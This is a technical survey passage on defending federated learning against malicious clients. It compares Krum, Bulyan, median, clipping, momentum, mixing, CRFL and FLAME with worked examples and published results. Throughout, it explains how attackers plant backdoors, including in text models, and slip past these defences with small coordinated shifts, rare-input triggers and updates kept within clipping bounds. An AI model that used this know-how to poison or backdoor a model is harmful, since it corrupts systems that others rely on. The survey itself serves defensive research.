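The same factor was already present in the original proof for Krum, published as *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017). Blanchard and colleagues show that Krum's result points on average in a useful direction provided that

$$\eta(n, f)\,\sqrt{d}\,\sigma < \|g\|,$$

where $g$ is the true gradient and $\eta$ is a factor that grows with $n$ and $f$. For 50 clients and $f = 10$, their formula gives $\eta \approx 20$. The gradient's typical entry would have to be about 20 times as large as the noise on it. Larger training batches reduce the noise, but halving it takes four times as many examples. And near the end of training $g$ approaches zero, so the condition has to fail eventually. The proof accordingly promises only that the model reaches a region where the gradient is small compared with $\eta\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$,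 and the attackers have a free hand inside that region.

Working parameter by parameter has the same problem. The coordinate-wise median would catch the single enormous change, but it lets through a small error on every parameter, and $d$ small errors together have a length proportional to $\sqrt{d}$. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) compares the median and trimmed mean with the best possible rules. If $\sigma$ now bounds the standard deviation in every direction and the malicious share is $f/n$, the median and trimmed mean have a worst-case error of order $\sigma\sqrt{d f/n}$, while the best rules achieve $\sigma\sqrt{f/n}$. For a million parameters, these bounds differ by a factor of 1,000. *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) recommends the median and trimmed mean as simple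 and fast when there are few parameters.

### Bulyan

El Mhamdi and colleagues designed Bulyan to stop the attack on a single parameter. It combines a distance rule with a parameter-by-parameter one.

1. The server runs Krum, sets the winner aside and runs Krum again on the rest, until it has selected $n - 2f$ updates.
2. For each parameter, it finds the median of the selected values and averages the $n - 4f$ values closest to it.

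If a malicious update with one enormous entry passes the first step, the second step discards that entry. El Mhamdi and colleagues proved that this cuts the attacker's leeway from order $\sqrt{d}$ to order $1/\sqrt{d}$.

Bulyan needs $n \ge 4f + 3$ so that each run of Krum has enough inputs and honest updates remain a clear majority of those selected. It therefore needs at least eleven clients in total to tolerate two malicious ones, and with the seven in the example it can tolerate only one.

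| Rule | Requirement | Largest $f$ with 50 clients | Server's work per round, in order of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | $n \ge 2f + 1$ | 24 | $d\,n\log n$ |
| Trimmed mean | $n \ge 2f + 1$ | 24 | $d\,n\log n$ |
| Geometric median | malicious weight under one half | 24, with equal weights | $n\,d$ per repetition |
| Krum and Multi-Krum | $n \ge 2f + 3$ | 23 | $n^2(d + \log n)$ |
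| Bulyan | $n \ge 4f + 3$ | 11 | $n^2 d$ |

Despite its stricter requirement, Bulyan does not protect against small shifts on every parameter. Baruch and colleagues point out that the shifts which get past Krum and the trimmed mean also get past Bulyan, because it combines the two. This doesn't contradict the proof by El Mhamdi and colleagues, since a deviation can be small on each parameter but large across all of them combined.

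### Why a bound on the error does not rule out a backdoor

Guarantees such as $(f, \kappa)$-robustness limit how far the server's result can be from the honest average, but not the direction of the difference, which is what an attacker planting a backdoor mostly cares about.

Small errors in the median can accumulate on a parameter that affects only how the model treats triggered inputs. Honest clients have no such inputs, so their updates to it are noise around zero. Subtracting 1 from every number in the second version of the example gives such a case: the honest clients send −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.2, both malicious clients send 0.2, and the median is 0.1. An error of this size on an ordinary parameter would raise the honest clients' loss, so their updates in the next round would pull the parameter back, but here the error doesn't affect their loss. After 100 such rounds the parameter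 has moved by 10, although the error in each round is within the guaranteed bound.

Real models don't fully separate the main task from the backdoor, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues observed that honest training gradually removes some backdoors. But proofs of convergence don't guarantee this removal, because they cover only the honest clients' loss, which includes no triggered inputs.

Robust rules still make backdoor attacks harder. A median or Krum ignores an update scaled up by 10 or 100 for model replacement, so the attacker has to fit the backdoor into updates of ordinary size, which usually takes more rounds or more clients. The guarantees don't establish whether a particular backdoor will work under that limit, because that depends on the model, the data and the trigger.

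### Where the result is allowed to lie

Most guarantees depend on how honest updates are distributed. Recent work instead uses validity conditions, which are purely geometric limits on where the result can lie. The classical condition, convex validity, requires the result to be a weighted average of honest updates. For one parameter, the result must lie between the lowest and highest honest values, which a median achieves. Cambus, Milentijević and colleagues (2026) explain in *Practical Validity Conditions for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning* why convex validity is unworkable for neural networks. With $n$ clients, $f$ of them malicious, and $d$ parameters, it requires $f < n/(d + 1)$, so tolerating one malicious client in a model with a million parameters takes more than a million clients.

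A weaker condition uses the smallest ball that contains all the honest updates. If the ball has radius $r$, the result must lie within $c \cdot r$ of its centre, for some constant $c$ that doesn't depend on $d$. With $c = 1$ this is still often impossible in high dimensions, but for larger $c$ an honest majority is enough. The table gives the proven values of $c$, worked out for two cases.

| Rule | Proven $c$ | 7 clients, 2 malicious | 50 clients, 20 malicious |
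|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible rule | below $\sqrt{2}$ | below 1.41 | below 1.41 |
| Average of the most tightly packed $n - f$ updates | $1 + \frac{2f}{n - f}$ | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Geometric median | $\frac{2(n - f)}{n - 2f}$ | 3.3 | 6 |
| Update with the smallest total distance to the others | $\frac{3n - 2f}{n - 2f}$ | 5.7 | 11 |

In the seven-client example, the ball is centred at 1.0 with a radius of 0.2, so the geometric median must lie within 0.67 of 1.0, though its actual error is 0.1.

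The two strongest rules in the table are impractical with many clients because both examine every group of $n - f$ updates. The geometric median is the best of the rules in the table that a server could run at scale. The proven constant is $\sqrt{d}$ for any rule that guarantees only that each parameter stays within the range of honest clients' values, as the coordinate-wise median does. This fits the statistical results above.

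Even when $c$ is constant, the condition still depends on the number of parameters $d$ through the radius $r$. Honest updates with independent noise lie about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$ from their average, so the ball grows with the model. The displacements used in A Little Is Enough and in the attack on a single parameter both fit inside it. The condition adds a guarantee that holds for any attack and any data, including non-IID data.

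### Filtering by similarity to a robust reference

Zuo, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *H+*, keep the existing rules but use them differently. The server first computes a median, Krum or geometric median as a reference. It then picks a small random set of $r$ parameters and compares each client's values $y_k$ with the reference values $x_k$:

$$H = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{k=1}^{r} \frac{|x_k|}{|y_k - x_k| + |x_k|}.$$

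$H$ is 1 for identical values and approaches 0 for very different ones. The server subtracts a penalty for unusually large or small updates and records the best-scoring clients. It repeats this with other random sets of parameters, then averages the updates of the clients it recorded every time. The comparison takes little computation, but the server also has to compute the reference.

In the example, with the median of 1.1 as the reference and no penalty, the malicious updates of 10 score 0.11 and the honest ones score between 0.79 and 1. Averaging the five highest-scoring updates gives exactly 1.0, which improves on the median. If the malicious updates are 1.2 instead, the top five are 1.0, 1.1 and all three 1.2s. The server discards the honest 0.8 and 0.9, keeps both malicious updates and gets an average of 1.14, which is worse than the median alone.

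The published results are much better than this suggests. The table shows some accuracies, in percent, on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) with 50 clients that have very different data (Dirichlet parameter 0.2), 40% of them malicious.

| Attack | Rule | Rule alone | With H+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Median | 24.0 | 53.3 |
| Random noise | Krum | 22.3 | 53.1 |
| A Little Is Enough | Median | 28.7 | 53.0 |
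| Reversed updates | Geometric median | 3.2 | 52.7 |
| Fall of Empires | Krum | 5.7 | 53.3 |
| Fall of Empires | Geometric median | 0.7 | 14.4 |

The Fall of Empires attack tries to make the combined update point against the true gradient. The median did no worse under A Little Is Enough than under random noise, so most of its accuracy loss here probably comes from discarding updates from honest clients with unusual data. When clients' data were more similar (parameter 0.6), the median reached about 49% under both attacks. H+ averages many whole updates, so it recovers much of what the median discards.

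The paper says that H+ gives no benefit where the underlying rule fails, yet adding H+ raised the geometric median's accuracy from 3% to 53% under reversed updates. A rule's errors compound over a training run, but H+ may need only a roughly correct reference in each round. The penalty on unusual sizes may also filter out some malicious updates. H+ works best when the length of the list is at least the number of honest clients, so the operator again needs an estimate of $f$. The reported accuracies are the highest reached during training, and the attacks in the main comparison are designed to lower accuracy, not to plant backdoors.

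### Making distance rules cheaper

Computing distances between 50 updates with millions of entries takes seconds each round. In *Dimensionality Reduction for Robust Federated Learning*, Zuo, Li and colleagues (2026) reduce this time by multiplying each update by a random matrix that shrinks it to 4,096 numbers while approximately preserving distances. The server runs the robust rule on the shortened updates, then applies the weight the rule gives each client to that client's full update.

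On CIFAR-10 with 10% malicious clients sending random noise, the compression cut Krum's time from 7.9 seconds to 0.07 and hardly changed its accuracy, which went from 67.5% to 67.2%. The geometric median's time fell from 0.96 seconds to 0.11. Rules that had failed without the compression generally still failed with it. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 classes, Krum did not converge under the Fall of Empires attack in either case. As with H+, the accuracies are the highest reached during training, and none of the attacks plants a backdoor.

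On Tiny-ImageNet with 30% malicious clients, compression lowered Bulyan's accuracy by about five to seven points in the three attacks where it converged, so the paper's description of the speed-up as "almost for free" is too generous for Bulyan. The loss may occur because Bulyan's second step treats each parameter separately, which a single weight per client can't reproduce. The test was also outside Bulyan's guarantee, which requires at least 63 clients when 15 are malicious, and there were only 50.

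The theory also allows for some loss, because compression multiplies the part of the error bound due to malicious clients by $(1 + \epsilon)/(1 - \epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is the largest relative error in the squared distances. For 50 clients, 100 rounds and 4,096 numbers, the paper's formula gives $\epsilon \approx 0.55$ at 99% confidence and a factor of about 3.5, though the measured losses were mostly far smaller.

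Compressing updates with a random matrix doesn't work with the coordinate-wise median or the trimmed mean, because the matrix mixes all the parameters together. It also doesn't fix the weakness that El Mhamdi and colleagues found. Compression preserves the distances between updates, so if Krum would miss an enormous change to one parameter in the full updates, it would also miss it in the compressed ones.

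## Limiting each client's influence by clipping, momentum and noise

The median and Krum select which updates to use, whereas clipping keeps every update in the average but limits its size. This limit counters an attacker who multiplies a backdoored update by 10 or 100.

### Norm clipping

The server sets a bound $\tau$ and shortens any longer update to that length without changing its direction:

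$$\text{clip}_\tau(x_i) = x_i \cdot \min\Big(1, \frac{\tau}{\|x_i\|}\Big).$$

It then averages the results as usual. In the seven-client example, clipping at 1.5 leaves the five honest updates unchanged and reduces each malicious update from 10 to 1.5, which lowers the average from 3.57 to 1.14.

With equal weights, $f$ malicious clients can add a vector of length at most $f\tau/n$ to the average in one round, which is 0.43 here. Clipping measures length from zero, so it treats −1.5 and 1.5 alike, and malicious clients do more damage by sending updates in the opposite direction to the honest ones. If both send −1.5, the average is 0.29, which is 0.71 below the honest average of 1.0. Sending 10, which is clipped to 1.5, produces an error of only 0.14.

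Even in a round where most of the selected clients are malicious, the model still moves by at most $\tau$. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) tested an attack in which malicious clients try to send the model back to its starting point when they form the majority in a round. Training did not converge without clipping. In a second test, on non-IID MNIST data with five malicious clients out of 20, the median and the geometric median failed against this attack unless the server also clipped. Clipping did not hurt performance under the other attack in that test.

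### How small contributions add up

Clipping limits how far malicious clients can move the model in one round, but they can still move it further over many rounds. If a backdoored model lies at distance $D$ from the current one, malicious clients that take part in every round need at least $Dn/(f\tau)$ rounds to reach it. With one malicious client among 30 ($f = 1$, $n = 30$), a clipping bound of $\tau = 3$ and a distance of $D = 2$, the attack takes at least 20 rounds, whereas model replacement without clipping takes one. The number is usually higher in practice because honest clients may pull the model back.

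Attackers can also keep their updates well below the bound. Suppose the two malicious clients always send 1.2, and the honest updates vary independently from round to round with a standard deviation of 0.14. The average is then too high by 0.057, close to its random variation in a single round (0.045). After 100 rounds this error adds up to 5.7, but the random variation adds up to only about 0.45 because most of it cancels.

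Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proved that this weakness affects any method that ignores which client sent which update in earlier rounds. That includes the median, the trimmed mean, the geometric median, Krum and Bulyan. Even with IID data and a bowl-shaped loss, there are problems on which the final loss stays above the minimum by an amount of order

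$$\frac{f}{n}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{\mu},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the honest gradients and $\mu$ measures how steeply the bowl curves. The flatter the bowl, the larger the error, and no amount of further training removes it.

### Centred clipping

Karimireddy and colleagues proposed two changes. The first is to measure each update's distance from a reference point $v$ near the expected aggregate instead of from zero.

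1. The server takes the previous round's result as the reference point $v$.
2. It computes each client's difference from the reference, $x_i - v$.
3. It shortens any difference longer than the radius $\tau$ to length $\tau$.
4. It adds the average of these differences to $v$:

$$v_{\text{new}} = v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i - v)\,\min\Big(1, \frac{\tau}{\|x_i - v\|}\Big).$$

In the seven-client example, with a reference of 1.0 and a radius of 0.2, the honest clients' differences from the reference cancel out. Clipping reduces each malicious 10 to a difference of 0.2, so the result is 1.057. Sending −10 instead would give 0.943, which is equally far from 1.0, so the attackers no longer gain anything by pushing backwards.

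The reference has to be roughly right. Starting from the plain average of 3.57, the same step moves the result only to 3.49, because it also shortens every honest client's difference from the reference to 0.2. The server can repeat the step, using each result as the next reference, but it would need more than 25 repetitions to get near 1. Karimireddy and colleagues found that one step was often enough, since the previous round's result is usually a good reference.

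The computation grows only linearly with $n$. Because the result is a plain average, the method is compatible in principle with secure aggregation. But if the server can't see individual updates, clients have to clip their own, which a malicious client won't do. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* suggests that clients could attach a cryptographic proof that their update is within the bound, but describes doing this efficiently as an open research problem.

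### Why momentum exposes a hidden attack

The second change is for each client to send a running average of its gradients, called momentum, instead of its latest gradient $g_i$:

$$m_i \leftarrow (1 - \beta)\,g_i + \beta\,m_i.$$

With $\beta = 0.9$ this averages over roughly the last ten rounds. Averaging mostly cancels the random part of an honest client's gradient, which differs each round, but it does not cancel a malicious push in the same direction every round. In the example, averaging cuts the honest standard deviation from 0.14 to about 0.045. A client that always sends 1.2 is then more than four standard deviations from the honest average, instead of within one and a half. The server can shrink the radius by the same factor, from 0.2 to about 0.06, and the two malicious clients can then shift the result by at most 0.018 from a correct reference.

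For IID data, Karimireddy and colleagues proved that with momentum the average squared gradient falls towards zero as training continues, at a rate of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{T}\Big(\frac{1}{n} + \frac{f}{n}\Big)}$$

after $T$ rounds. Their proof for centred clipping covers only $f/n \le 0.1$, and its error bound contains a constant of 4,000, so it is no guide to the error in a real system. In their CIFAR-10 experiments with 25 clients, momentum generally improved every robust rule they tried. Centred clipping did best in almost all cases, and with momentum it came close to training without attackers under A Little Is Enough.

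The argument requires the same clients to be malicious throughout. If the malicious set can change every round, the lower bound above applies to every algorithm, including those with memory. Momentum therefore suits a consortium whose members all take part in each round. It is less useful for an app that selects a given phone once in thousands of rounds, because the phone has almost no recent gradients to average.

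### Honest clients with unusual data

Momentum averages out noise that changes from round to round, but not the lasting differences between clients' data. Updates from an honest hospital with unusual patients push the model in the same direction every round, as a persistent attacker's updates do.

*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) gives a simple case in which robust rules fail without any attacker. If six clients send 1 and five send −1, the average is 0.09, but the median and Krum can only return 1 or −1. On MNIST data in which some digits were much rarer than others, several rules learned only the two or three most common digits. The table shows this result alongside a "mimic" attack on non-IID data with equally common digits. In that attack, all the malicious clients copy one honest client. No filter can catch them by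 inspecting their updates, because each one matches an honest update, but together they give that client's data far too much weight.

| Rule | Accuracy (%), no malicious clients, some digits rare | Accuracy (%), mimic attack by 5 of 25 clients |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8 | 92.7 |
| Krum | 89.9 | 37.3 |
| Median | 80.4 | 64.3 |
| Geometric median | 82.6 | 78.9 |
| Centred clipping | 98.8 | 91.5 |

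Centred clipping did well because it shortens unusual updates without discarding them.

### The error that no algorithm can remove

Even below the limit on $f/n$ for non-IID data, some error is unavoidable. Suppose $n - f$ clients send one gradient and the other $f$ send a gradient that differs from it by a fixed vector of length $D$. There are two possibilities.

- The $f$ clients are malicious, and the honest average is what the majority sent.
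- The $f$ clients are honest, and $f$ members of the majority are malicious. The minority then makes up a share $p = f/(n - f)$ of the honest clients and shifts the honest average by $pD$.

The server receives the same messages either way and must return the same model. In one of the two cases, the honest gradient at that model therefore has length at least $pD/2$. The honest clients' disagreement in the second case is $G^2 = p(1 - p)D^2$, and substituting this gives

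$$\|\nabla L_H\|^2 \;\ge\; \frac{p^2D^2}{4} \;=\; \frac{1}{4}\cdot\frac{f}{n - 2f}\,G^2 \;\ge\; \frac{1}{4}\cdot\frac{f}{n}\,G^2.$$

The bound grows with both the share of malicious clients and the difference between clients' data. It applies to every algorithm whose only information is the clients' messages, while Chen and colleagues' lower bound applies to robust rules set to tolerate $f$ malicious clients.

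A large model can sometimes avoid the problem by fitting every honest client's data at once, because the honest clients' gradients then all vanish at the same point and so don't differ there. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that in this case training can reach an exact optimum if the clients' data don't differ too much.

### Bucketing and nearest-neighbour mixing

Bucketing makes honest updates more alike before the server applies a robust rule. The server shuffles the clients at random, divides them into groups of $s$, averages the updates in each group and applies the rule to the averages. This cuts the variance by a factor of $s$, but one malicious client corrupts its whole group's average, so the malicious share can also grow by a factor of $s$. With 20 clients in pairs, five malicious clients can corrupt five of the ten averages, and a median is reliable only when fewer than half of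 its inputs are corrupted.

Nearest-neighbour mixing, from *Fixing by Mixing*, replaces each update with the average of the $n - f$ updates closest to it, including itself. In the seven-client example with $f = 2$, the five nearest neighbours of every honest update are the five honest updates, so each becomes their average, 1.0. Each malicious update of 10 becomes 4.66. The median of the mixed values is 1.0, compared with 1.1 before mixing.

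Mixing can also help the attackers, because it pulls honest updates towards any cluster of malicious ones that resembles them. If the attackers send 1.2, four of the seven mixed values are 1.14, so the median is also 1.14.

*Fixing by Mixing* proves that a rule with robustness coefficient $\kappa$ has, after mixing, a coefficient of at most

$$\kappa' = \frac{8f}{n - f}(\kappa + 1).$$

When $\kappa$ stays bounded, the error remaining after mixing grows as $(f/n)\,G^2$, which matches the lower bound apart from a constant factor. But $\kappa'$ is smaller than $\kappa$ only if $f/n$ is below $\kappa/(8 + 9\kappa)$, a threshold that is always less than one ninth. Above this threshold, the case for mixing depends on experiments.

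Those experiments are encouraging. The table gives the lowest accuracy, in percent, across five attacks on MNIST. Four of the 17 clients were malicious, and the data differed greatly between clients (Dirichlet parameter 0.1). Training without malicious clients reached 98%.

| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2 | 36.1 | 70.1 |
| Geometric median | 57.9 | 39.8 | 75.3 |
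| Median | 19.5 | 42.8 | 75.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5 | 42.8 | 79.0 |

These are again the highest accuracies reached during training, but mixing still looks like the better choice when the server has enough computing power. Mixing requires the distances between all pairs of updates, which takes about as much computation as Krum, while bucketing takes almost none.

### Choosing the clipping radius

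A fixed bound is hard to choose because honest updates shrink as training proceeds. *FTA* (2023) adapts the bound each round by ignoring the largest and smallest updates and averaging the lengths of the rest. Ignoring too few updates makes the bound unreliable. In the seven-client example, dropping one update from each end leaves an update of length 10 in the average and gives a bound of 2.84, while the median length would give 1.1. Some defences, such as FLAME, also combine clipping with a filter.

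Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*, derived a radius for centred clipping from the malicious share and the spread of the honest updates:

$$\tau^2 = \frac{n - f}{f}\Big(\|v - \bar{x}\|^2 + s^2\Big),$$

where $\bar{x}$ and $s^2$ are the mean and variance of the honest updates. The server doesn't know these, so it estimates $\bar{x}$ by the median and $s$ by the median absolute deviation, the median distance of the values from their own median. For the seven clients and a reference of 1.0, the true values give a radius of 0.22. The estimates, 1.1 and 0.2, give 0.35. On MNIST, a rule using the estimates did about as well as the same rule with the true values.

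They also proved that centred clipping has a breakdown point of one half if the radius is right, but that repeating it until it settles leaves a bias. With a radius of 0.2, the seven-client example settles at 1.1 even if it starts from the correct 1.0, because each update of 10 still counts as a difference of 0.2. Their alternative gives no weight to updates outside the radius. It stays at 1.0 in this case, but does worse if the attackers send 1.2, because it then discards the honest 0.8 and settles at 1.1, whereas centred clipping settles at 1.07.

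The experiments show the same trade-off. The table gives percentage accuracies on MNIST with seven malicious clients out of 20 and half of the data sorted by digit before being divided among the clients. The "centred clipping" column is for an equivalent rule based on the Huber loss.

| Attack | Centred clipping | Dropping updates outside the radius | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Little Is Enough | 94.3 | 91.5 | 91.9 |
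| Mimic | 96.0 | 94.1 | 92.1 |
| Fall of Empires, large updates | 81.5 | 96.5 | 57.8 |
| Bit-flipping | 9.8 | 95.4 | 83.6 |

Centred clipping failed badly here under bit-flipping, although it had done well in earlier work. Wang, Sheng and colleagues point out that the earlier tests used malicious updates no larger than honest ones. An operator who doesn't know which attack to expect has good reason to prefer dropping the outliers, because that method lost two or three points in its bad cases, while centred clipping lost almost everything in one of its bad cases.

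In *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) have the server train on a small trusted dataset to get a reference direction, rather than estimate one from possibly malicious updates. The server then rescales each client's update and turns it towards that direction, with a larger turn for updates that diverge more. This relaxes the usual limit on the share of malicious clients, but only if the server has suitable reference data.

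### Clipping and noise against backdoors

*Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* tested clipping against a backdoor that made a digit classifier label certain writers' 7s as 1s. The server selected 30 of the 3,383 writers in each round, and one of the 30 was always malicious. The attacker knew the clipping bound and trained its model so that the scaled-up update stayed within it. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had a length below 2. A bound of 3 stopped the backdoor with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy, but a bound of 5 did not stop it.

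Adding a little random noise to every parameter made the bound of 5 work too. The noise tends to blur the small, precise changes that a backdoor depends on. The technique comes from differential privacy, which uses clipping and noise to hide whether any one client took part. The noise used here is too small to give meaningful privacy, so papers call the technique weak differential privacy.

The test favoured the defence in one respect, because honest clients could hold correctly labelled examples of the targeted 7s and train against the backdoor. Other results are more mixed. In *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020), clipping at 10 cut attack success on CIFAR-10 from 90% to 26% without affecting ordinary accuracy. On sentiment-labelled tweets, clipping left attack success at 43%, and adding weak noise lowered it only to 35%. For three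 backdoors in a model trained on Reddit comments, clipping alone left success rates of 60% to 70%.

Stronger noise defends better but lowers the model's ordinary accuracy more. When each client added enough noise to protect its own privacy, the attack's success rates on Reddit fell to between 43% and 55%. In another of the paper's tests, this kind of noise left ordinary accuracy at 62%, much lower than with clipping or weak noise. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found the same trade-off for word prediction. Their backdoor survived moderate clipping and noise if the attacker controlled at least 5% of a round's clients, and the settings that stopped it also greatly reduced ordinary accuracy.

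### Backdoors on rare inputs

A size limit works best against backdoors that need a large change to the model. In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) looked for backdoors that need only a small change. They collected photographs of Southwest Airlines planes, which do not appear in CIFAR-10, and labelled them "truck". Other versions used digits from nineteenth- and twentieth-century Swedish church records, or tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos.

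These backdoors can stay within a norm limit because honest clients have few or no such inputs. Their training therefore does not undo the backdoor, and the attacker can build it up through many small updates. When honest clients held half of the rare images with correct labels, the attack weakened but remained fairly strong.

Second, the required change to the model can be small. Most neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that the network misclassifies them. Suppose that changes of size at most $\varepsilon$ would make the clean model misclassify each of $k$ rare images as the attacker wants. Under a technical condition on one layer of the network, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues proved that a change to that layer of size at most

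$$\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{k}}{\rho_{\min}}$$

produces the same misclassifications on the unaltered images and leaves the model's output on ordinary training data as it was. Here $\rho_{\min}$ is the smallest singular value of the matrix of that layer's activations, and it is larger when the layer represents the images more distinctly. So a model that is easy to fool with altered inputs is also easy to backdoor with a small update.

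To stay within the limit, the attacker trains on a mixture of rare and ordinary images. Whenever its model drifts too far from the global model, the attacker moves it back to the nearest point within the limit. In the experiments on CIFAR-10 and tweets, an attacker that took part once every ten rounds got past clipping, Krum, Multi-Krum, the geometric median and weak noise. Taking part less often slowed the attack but didn't stop it.

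Adding more noise defended against the Southwest backdoor but lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 as a whole. Accuracy fell furthest on correctly labelled Southwest planes, so the defence most harmed honest clients with unusual data. Krum had a similar effect and never selected a client that held Southwest images, whether honest or malicious.

*FTA*, which plants backdoors with triggers that can vary between inputs, also relies on small updates. In the paper's tests, defending with an adaptive clipping bound weakened earlier attacks on three image datasets but had less effect on FTA. On a fourth dataset, of handwritten characters, FTA converged slowly but still reached a success rate above 98%.

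### What the CRFL certificate covers

None of these experiments rules out a better attack. *CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) uses clipping and noise to prove that a backdoor within certain limits cannot change particular predictions. The method changes both training and testing.

1. In each round the server averages the updates, clips the parameters of the whole global model to a length $\rho_t$ and adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each parameter. It skips the noise in the last round.
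2. After training, it makes 1,000 copies of the model, each with different random noise.
3. For each test input, the copies vote on the class.

If the vote is decisive, the server calculates a radius for that input. The certificate guarantees that a model trained without the backdoor would have given the same answer, provided that the trigger changed each poisoned training example by less than the radius. For $f$ identical attackers, the formula simplifies to

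$$\text{radius} = \frac{\sigma}{f\,a\,L}\sqrt{\frac{-\ln\big(1 - (\sqrt{p_A} - \sqrt{p_B})^2\big)}{2\prod_t \big(2\Phi(\rho_t/\sigma) - 1\big)}}.$$

Here $p_A$ and $p_B$ are bounds on the vote shares of the first and second classes, and $L$ bounds how fast the gradient changes with the data. Each attacker's strength $a$ is the product of its weight in the average, scaling factor, number of training steps, learning rate and poisoned share of each batch. The product under the root covers the rounds after the attack, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

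With the paper's MNIST settings, vote shares of 0.7 and 0.1, and one attacker who scales its update by 10, the radius is about 1.3. The test triggers had a size of 0.1, well inside the radius. But changing 32 pixels from black (0) to white (1) is a change of 5.7, which is outside it. If the attacker scales its update by 100, the radius falls to 0.13.

With these settings, no realistic number of clean training rounds after the attack would noticeably increase the radius. In principle, extra rounds should increase it, because each factor in the product is below 1, but $\rho_t/\sigma$ is at least 200, which makes the factors extremely close to 1. The experiments also found no increase in the largest radius.

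The certificate also assumes that the attackers all attack in the same round, behave honestly afterwards, and produce their updates by training on poisoned data and scaling the result by a known factor. A server can't check these assumptions, and a Byzantine client could send something else. The proof requires a convex loss, and the experiments used logistic regression, a much simpler model than a neural network. Xie, Chen and colleagues suggest that the method could cover rare-input backdoors by treating the whole image as the trigger, but they did not test this, and the change to each example would be far larger than a few pixels.

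Adding more noise increases CRFL's certified radius but lowers accuracy, both in the original CRFL experiments and in *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023), which tested CRFL against newer backdoor attacks. CRFL is therefore most useful for comparing how noise, clipping and the number of attackers affect a simple model. It does not certify that a deployed neural network is free of backdoors.

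## Removing updates that look unlike the others

Clipping and noise affect honest and malicious updates alike, so they also degrade what honest clients contribute. If the server could tell which updates were malicious, it could leave them out and average the rest. Without reference data, it can only compare the updates with one another. Every filter of this kind therefore assumes that attackers leave a recognisable pattern in the comparison, but the assumed pattern differs between methods.

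### FLAME

Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021), in *FLAME*, look for updates that point in an unusual direction. Each round has four steps.

1. The server computes the cosine distance between every pair of updates, which depends on the angle between them: $c_{ij} = 1 - \frac{x_i \cdot x_j}{\|x_i\|\,\|x_j\|}$. It is 0 for updates in the same direction and 2 for opposite ones.
2. The server runs HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that groups nearby points and labels the rest as outliers. It accepts only a cluster with more than half of the clients and drops everyone else.
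3. It takes the median length $S$ of all the updates, including the rejected ones, and clips the accepted updates to that length.
4. It averages the accepted updates and adds random noise with standard deviation $\lambda S$ to every parameter.

In the seven-client example there is only one parameter, so an update's direction is just its sign. If the malicious clients send −10, the server removes their updates by clustering, clips the honest 1.2 to the median length of 1.1, and gets an average of 0.98. If they send 10, clustering doesn't remove their updates because they point the same way as the honest ones, but clipping cuts each 10 to 1.1 and the average is 1.01.

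Noise is for malicious updates that are unusual in neither direction nor length. Nguyen and colleagues take the amount from differential privacy:

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{2\ln\frac{1.25}{\delta}},$$

where smaller values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ mean stronger privacy. They argue that a sufficiently private model is free of backdoors, because it would come out much the same with or without the poisoned data. They prove this only for linear models. The formula also asks for an enormous amount of noise if the privacy is to mean anything. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, $\lambda$ is 4.8, so the noise on each single parameter would be nearly five times as large as a typical whole update. Any setting that leaves a large network usable must have a far weaker privacy guarantee, and the case for FLAME on such networks is experimental.

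In the experiments, filtering first reduced the noise needed to remove a backdoor. On network traffic from household devices, with 40 of 100 clients malicious, noise alone removed the backdoor completely only at a standard deviation of 0.10, which cut clean accuracy to 54%. After clustering and clipping, a standard deviation of 0.01 was enough, and clean accuracy stayed at 100%. FLAME also reduced the success rate of a rare-input backdoor on CIFAR-10 from 43% to 4%, though clean accuracy fell from 84% to 79%.

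### Where FLAME's protection ends

Nguyen and colleagues varied the share of malicious clients from 25% to 60% on images, text and network traffic. Below 50%, attack success was zero. At exactly 50% the filter accepted every model, and above 50% the defence failed. The second step makes failure above 50% unavoidable, because when most clients are malicious, any cluster with more than half of the clients must include some malicious ones and may consist almost entirely of them.

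Even with an honest majority, attackers can get past the clustering. In one test, 80 of 200 clients were malicious, and each poisoned a different, randomly chosen share of its data, between 5% and 20%. This left no clear gap between honest and malicious models. With clustering alone, attack success was 100%. The full FLAME method reduced it to zero while still identifying almost none of the attackers, so nearly all of the protection came from clipping and noise. On very non-IID data, FLAME also stopped recognising the malicious models, but the backdoor still failed and clean accuracy dropped by only about one point.

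FLAME's filter keeps no record of earlier rounds, so it can exclude the same honest hospital with unusual patients every time.

### FoolsGold and clients that are too similar

FoolsGold, which Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh proposed in 2018, defends against an attacker with many fake accounts. Accounts that share an aim tend to send updates in nearly the same direction, so FoolsGold gives a client less weight the more its updates resemble another client's. This is nearly the opposite of FLAME, which accepts a tight cluster of updates if it is large enough.

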